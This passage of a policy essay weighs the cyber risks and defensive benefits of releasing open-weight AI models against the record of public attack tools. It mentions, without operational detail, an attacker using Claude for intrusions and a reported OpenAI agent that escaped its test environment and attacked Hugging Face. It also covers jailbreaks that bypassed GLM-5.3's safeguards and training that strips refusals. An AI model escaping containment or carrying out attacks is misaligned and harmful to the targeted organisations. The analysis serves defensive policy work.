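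Uren also thinks the attacker could now do as well with an open model running on his own computer. That is plausible, since the models the attacker used are no longer among the strongest, but nobody has tested it on this case. Banning open models would not have stopped him, because he didn't use one. However, a company that runs a closed model can learn from a case like this and watch for the same behaviour from other customers. No company would have been in a position to do that if he had run an open model himself.

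It is harder to say how many of the 14 companies he could have entered without AI. Unskilled criminals were breaking into systems with public tools and factory passwords long before this, as Mirai's operators did. But the case does show that he didn't need to understand the work Claude was doing for him.

### What investigators have seen

Recorded Future found that most attackers who used AI in the first half of 2026 were adding it to methods they already had. One example was PromptSpy, Android malware that used Google's closed Gemini model to work out how to keep running on different makes of phone. Other attackers used models to write meaningless code to confuse analysts. Baker told Axios in June that much of the AI-written malware and exploit code researchers were finding in real attacks was not very good, and that few criminals yet had the skill to use AI to work on a much larger scale.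 The developer of TuxBot, the partly broken botnet written with a language model, fits Baker's description.

Evidence from the autumn is more worrying. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs built for red teams that let an AI model plan and run an attack with ordinary hacking tools. Attackers combined these frameworks with cheap open models or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. Artex, the framework getting the most attention, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using it.

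These frameworks work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run against many targets at once. But the agency said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the tools they ran gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get. The attacks were also noisy and so easy to detect, although future frameworks may be quieter. The agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. That is little help to organisations with no security staff. Attackers can now find a forgotten password or access key within minutes, when it would previously have gone unnoticed for years.

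A rise in AI-assisted attacks does not necessarily mean a rise in attacks overall. Some of the people using Artex probably attacked companies before and have switched tools, as others moved from Cobalt Strike to Sliver. Noisy frameworks are also easy for investigators to recognise. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, early in November, experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. The UK's cyber chief nevertheless thought an unprecedented rise in incidents was a real prospect in the coming months.

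It is also unclear how much open models contributed to the rise. The agency mentioned both open models and illegal resellers, so attackers who lost one source could turn to the other. The resellers are easier to act against, because a developer can cancel a stolen account.

### Defensive uses

Defenders can run an open model on their own computers, so they don't have to send passwords, customer records or unpublished flaws to another company. They can also adapt it to a particular job, and its developer can't withdraw it. In 2025 the NCSC predicted that releasing capable open models would probably make it easier to build AI tools for both attack and defence.

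Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used one of them, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against an attack in July 2026. The attacker was an AI agent that had escaped OpenAI's test environment and reached the internet, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos replied that this was overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face also has far more AI expertise than most victims.

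Axios reports that the companies Graphistry and Semgrep found the open model GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. CAISI judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models at cyber tasks in general. Both findings could be right if open models are better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which would favor defenders. But an earlier evaluation cited by Uren found Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 weaker than closed models at both. Cisco has released Antares, a set of small open models built to find flaws in code.

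The largest measured gains have come from closed models. Recorded Future reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, compared with 22 after earlier testing with Opus 4.6. The open model GLM-5.2 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 on the institute's short tasks, so 22 is probably a better guide to what an open model could have done for Mozilla in mid-2026. It is only a rough guide, since Mozilla may have put more effort into the later search.

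Finding flaws does not protect anyone until somebody writes a fix and users install it. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that David Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders for now. He doesn't think autonomous defensive systems are mature enough to rely on. One likely reason is that mistakes have worse consequences for defenders. If an attacker's agent crashes a server, the attacker can move on to another target, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts one down may stop a hospital from working.

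AI-assisted defence can also create more work. Linux developers fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month in autumn 2026, and administrators have to decide which fixes to install first. Software makers can make exploits like GLM-5.3's less useful by releasing each update as soon as they publish the code for its fixes.

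## Where the comparison with model weights holds and where it fails

Thirty years of experience with public attack tools is a guide to open models only where the tools and the models are alike. The table compares them on the points that mattered most for attack code.

| Property | Released attack code | Released model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Impossible | Impossible |
| Copying | Free and quick | Free, but a strong model fills hundreds of gigabytes |
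| Adaptation | Programmers add exploits and change targets | Further training removes refusals and can add skills |
| Ageing | An exploit loses value as owners install the fix | A model can look for other flaws |
| Traces | Detection rules recognise known code | A model can write new code each time |
| Skill needed | Enough to choose and run the tool | Less, because the model does part of the work |
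| Running costs | Close to nothing | Expensive hardware or a paid host |
| Other uses | Mostly security testing and research | Most work that involves text or code |

### What they have in common

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways open models differ from closed ones. More people can get them, users can change them more freely and run them on their own machines, and the developer cannot withdraw them or monitor their use. Mirai's source code shares all five properties.

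Sharing attack tools or model weights is risky even when only approved people receive them. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and a week later the weights had leaked, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). Vetting buyers had at least kept Cobalt Strike from criminals for a few years. A developer can avoid such leaks by letting approved users work with a model on the developer's own servers, so that they never receive the weights.

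Whoever downloads a model gets expensive work for almost nothing, as Mirai's operators did. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while renting the machines to run it cost about $4 an hour.

Adaptation may go further with weights than with attack code. The German site KIberblick reported in *GLM-5.3* (2026) that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2, and that the whole improvement came from later training. The score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. GLM-5.2 was already public, so anyone with enough data, computing power and expertise could have attempted the same, though few criminals have all three. Tests at release can therefore understate what a model will be able to do after further training, which is why Seger and colleagues wanted developers to include such changes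 in their risk assessments.

### Where a model differs from an exploit

An exploit stops working on a machine once the owner installs the fix, but a model can still be used to find other flaws. This advantage doesn't last indefinitely, because defenders can search the same programs with the same model or a better one. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic. A later open model can't exploit those flaws on machines with the fixes installed. But programmers keep introducing new flaws, so a model probably stays useful longer than a single exploit.

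Defenders may lose more on detection, because they could read a public tool's source code and write rules to detect it, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) warns that AI can produce variants of malware that rules based on known code will miss. But such rules were already working poorly. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, cites a finding that up to 94% of the malicious programs discovered by 2018 could change their own code. An intruder also has to scan networks and try passwords, which leaves traces whoever wrote the program. The AI attack frameworks that the NCSC described in November 2026 were noisy and ran ordinary hacking tools.

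The effect on skill seems more serious. Litvak found that attackers mostly ignored public tools that took real understanding to use. A model can read the documentation and run such a tool for its user, so releasing a capable model may also make older public tools more dangerous. Fussell worried similarly about models that assemble whole attacks from published techniques. But a model can't easily supply knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how the engineers at a particular plant run their equipment, so that obstacle to reusing Stuxnet would remain.

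Like Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 is hard to run privately. It has about 753 billion parameters and fills 1,508 gigabytes. The smallest compressed version KIberblick listed still takes 217 gigabytes and performs noticeably worse. A 467-gigabyte version just fits on an Apple desktop that costs a little over €10,000. KIberblick argued that anyone who could pay for this could also have paid $20 for access to a closed model, so the release lowered the barrier for attackers less than the headlines suggested. It added that no provider can cut off a model running at home.

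Attackers who rent access instead may be easier to watch. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers might be able to arrange some monitoring with companies that host particular models. This would resemble the action against Cobalt Strike's servers. It would miss people who use their own hardware, and an attacker might not need to run a model for long. Seger and colleagues noted that finding one critical flaw could be enough.

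Withers thinks running costs could favour attackers, because a defender has to protect everything and an attacker can choose one target. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 would cost about $46 at advertised prices. If checking a program for flaws cost the same, a company with 1,000 programs would pay $46,000, while an attacker could stop after the first success. The argument is weaker for widely used software such as Firefox, where one search and one set of fixes can protect all users, so they don't each have to pay. It is stronger for things that differ between organisations, such as forgotten accounts and badly configured servers.

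Most of what people do with an open model has nothing to do with hacking. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to support research, competition and outside scrutiny, and to let more people decide how a model should behave. Society therefore loses far more when a model is withheld than when a password extractor is. Seger and colleagues accept these benefits but suggest that developers could provide many of them by giving auditors and researchers special access. Such access would do little for a hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers so that its patients' records stay there.

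### Lessons borrowed from software flaws

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called its gradual release of the model an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model to show that withholding it was futile, and one of them objected that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

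Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that these lessons would transfer. They reasoned that publication helps attackers who can use the knowledge but could not have got it otherwise. It helps defenders if they also lacked the knowledge, if more people then work on a solution, and if a good solution exists and spreads easily. The people who gain most are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made exploit code extends this zone to people with very little skill, and released weights extend it to people who can't afford to train a model.

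Shevlane and Dafoe argued that publishing software flaws often helps defenders, because the software's maker can usually write a complete fix within weeks and send it out automatically. But misuse of AI often exploits human habits. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and nobody can issue a fix for people's trust in a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

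Shevlane and Dafoe's main example doesn't fit AI-assisted hacking very well, because hacking exploits weaknesses in software, which can be fixed. But weights don't reveal a particular flaw, as a published exploit does, so defenders have to run the model, find the flaws and fix them one by one. The record also suggests that Shevlane and Dafoe were too optimistic about software, since many owners install fixes late, as they did with BlueKeep. This is part of why the gap between computer security and AI is narrower than they thought.

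Seger and colleagues used the same framework to argue that some future models would be too risky to release openly, at least at first. They added that software users usually want updates because fixes protect them, but someone misusing a model has no reason to install an update that makes it refuse more. An open release can also weaken other companies' safeguards. In 2023, researchers used two open models to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests and also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

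### Marginal risk with numbers

Kapoor and colleagues objected that studies of misuse rarely showed how much risk open models added. They proposed six steps: describe the threat, establish the existing risk, identify the existing defences, look for evidence of extra risk, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state the assumptions. They checked seven studies and found six incomplete, including the one by Seger and colleagues on hacking.

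Kapoor and colleagues then applied the steps to searching for software flaws. Attackers already had Metasploit, as well as fuzzers, which feed software large amounts of unusual input until something breaks. In early 2024 the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to automate this search, and they judged the marginal risk to be low. They assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools and would use them, and that better models would not change the balance dramatically.

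As an example with invented numbers, suppose criminals would break into 1,000 companies next year without a new open model. After its release they use it in 300 break-ins, but they would have managed 200 of those anyway with public tools or other models, so the model adds 100. Defenders also use it to find and fix flaws, which prevents 60 break-ins. The marginal risk is 40 break-ins, for a total of 1,040. If the defenders who adopted the model already had something just as good, it might prevent only 10, and the marginal risk would be 90.

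The answer also depends on the comparison. The next table keeps the total of 1,040 and assumes the extra break-ins would be spread evenly over the year.

| What would have happened without the release | Break-ins | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has any AI models | 850 | 190 |
| Attackers and defenders keep the tools and models they already have | 1,000 | 40 |
| A rival releases an equally good model a month later | 1,037 | 3 |

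Every developer can use the last row to defend its own release, even if the releases together do a lot of harm. If five models came out in turn and each added 40 break-ins to the previous total, together they would add 200, although no developer would have added more than 4%. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore thought researchers should ignore whether somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That rule is sensible for governments and for agreements between companies, but it is harder on a company acting alone, since holding back may delay the harm by only a month.

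Nobody has real figures for the table. Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate was reasonable at the time, but it rested partly on a lack of evidence, and there is more evidence now. GLM-5.3 can build working browser exploits, and the NCSC has seen attackers using cheap open models. Defenders with access to the best closed models still have better tools, as Kapoor and colleagues assumed, but many organisations use no such tools.

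### Is restriction already pointless?

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren concluded from this that keeping dangerous models from criminals was "an unwinnable battle". He thought governments should tighten security in government and private systems, instead of demanding strong safeguards and export bans, to prepare for a time when everyone has a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on their desk.

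AISI also expects today's best hacking abilities to reach open models, but sees the lag as a chance to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models have a few months to act before similar abilities may become available without the same safeguards. On this view, even a few more months of lag would be useful.

The two views agree about what defenders should do, and events after Uren wrote partly support both. An open model good enough to write browser exploits arrived within about two months, but Barry estimates that it was six or seven months behind the closed models, and the full version is far too large for an ordinary desktop computer. Restriction can slow the spread of a capability even if it doesn't stop it. The delay matters mainly if defenders use it, and their record on that is mixed. News of the BlueKeep attacks, for example, had no visible effect on how quickly people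 installed the fix.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai's own tests put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, and behind both at exploiting them. The company said the release would benefit defenders and reported that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, but admitted that it would have no control over the weights once they were public.

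Z.ai publicly gave safety as its reason for delaying an open release, and a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, thought it was the first Chinese developer to do so, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the weights would probably get only the effects of that training.

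Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights on 28 August. According to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the licence requires companies with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue to pass a safety review before offering the model to others as a service. Everyone else may run it, change it and use it commercially. The clause could bring a few very large cloud companies under some control, but criminals can ignore it.

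A month later Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that did not work on Anthropic's protected models. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though it could help defenders too. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the finding is believable because AISI had also easily got past the refusals of an earlier Chinese open model. The same article reports that CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking. In October the security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 long attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

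The delay therefore did not produce safeguards that were hard to bypass. It is unclear whether it protected anyone in other ways, and KIberblick concluded that outsiders couldn't judge what the two weeks had achieved. The NCSC dates its "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks to September, just after the release, but it also mentioned stolen access to closed models, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the release caused the rise.

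### Choices for the next release

Delaying a model's release helps only if people fix flaws during the delay, and two weeks is short by the standards of software security. In 2021, vendors took an average of 52 days to fix flaws reported by Google's Project Zero, and owners need about a month to update half of their machines. At that pace, a model would have to stay private for nearly three months to protect half of the machines from flaws that defenders found with it on the first day. AI may have shortened the time needed to write a fix, but installing it still depends on people. A developer that waits three months also risks a rival releasing a similar model first.

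Giving defenders the model first can make a delay more useful if they use it on widely used software. Large security partners probably have good tools already. Scanning open-source projects for their maintainers, as Z.ai offered to do, may achieve more, because many maintainers would never have applied for access. Developers should also keep the weights on their own servers during the delay, given how quickly LLaMA leaked.

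Detection advice is harder to provide for a model than for a tool. FireEye could publish detection rules for its stolen tools because it knew exactly what they contained. An AI developer could instead let its model attack test networks and publish records of what it typically does. This would help most against attackers who use the model unchanged. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that attackers can train AI systems to evade a detector, which is a reason not to release the detector publicly. They also suggested preparing defensive tools and advice and publishing those rather than the riskier parts of the work.

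Some models may temporarily be too dangerous to release. De Gregorio would rather restrict particular abilities than whole models, for example when tests show that a model consistently writes working exploits for critical flaws. He suggests keeping the most sensitive parts or further training behind stricter access, but admits that this is technically difficult. One reason is that removing an ability from a release may not keep it out for long, since GLM-5.3 gained its hacking ability through extra training on a public base.

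Any threshold also needs to be set at a fixed level of risk. If a developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the best one already available, the answer will usually be no, and the acceptable level of risk will rise with every release. A fixed threshold avoids this, but it makes little difference unless it applies to most developers.

### Biology

Defenders can often repair the harm from attack tools by changing software, but biological misuse is harder to counter. A vaccine can't reach a billion people overnight, as a software update can. Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against at all, so publishing research that helps people make a dangerous one may do little to help defenders. They made the same point about uranium enrichment, since the design of a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

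This doesn't show that open models add much biological risk today. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for an attack, and noted that information may not be the main obstacle. Making a pathogen takes laboratory skill, some of which people learn only by practice, as with the engineering knowledge behind Stuxnet. But the two studies tested models from early 2024 or before, which were much weaker than today's.

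Evidence from attack tools can't show how releasing model weights would affect the risk of biological attacks. Criminals have used these tools thousands of times, mostly to make money, so researchers can study who adopted them and what followed. No similar record exists for biological weapons. Even if releasing Metasploit and Mimikatz did more good than harm, that would be no reason to expect the same of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.
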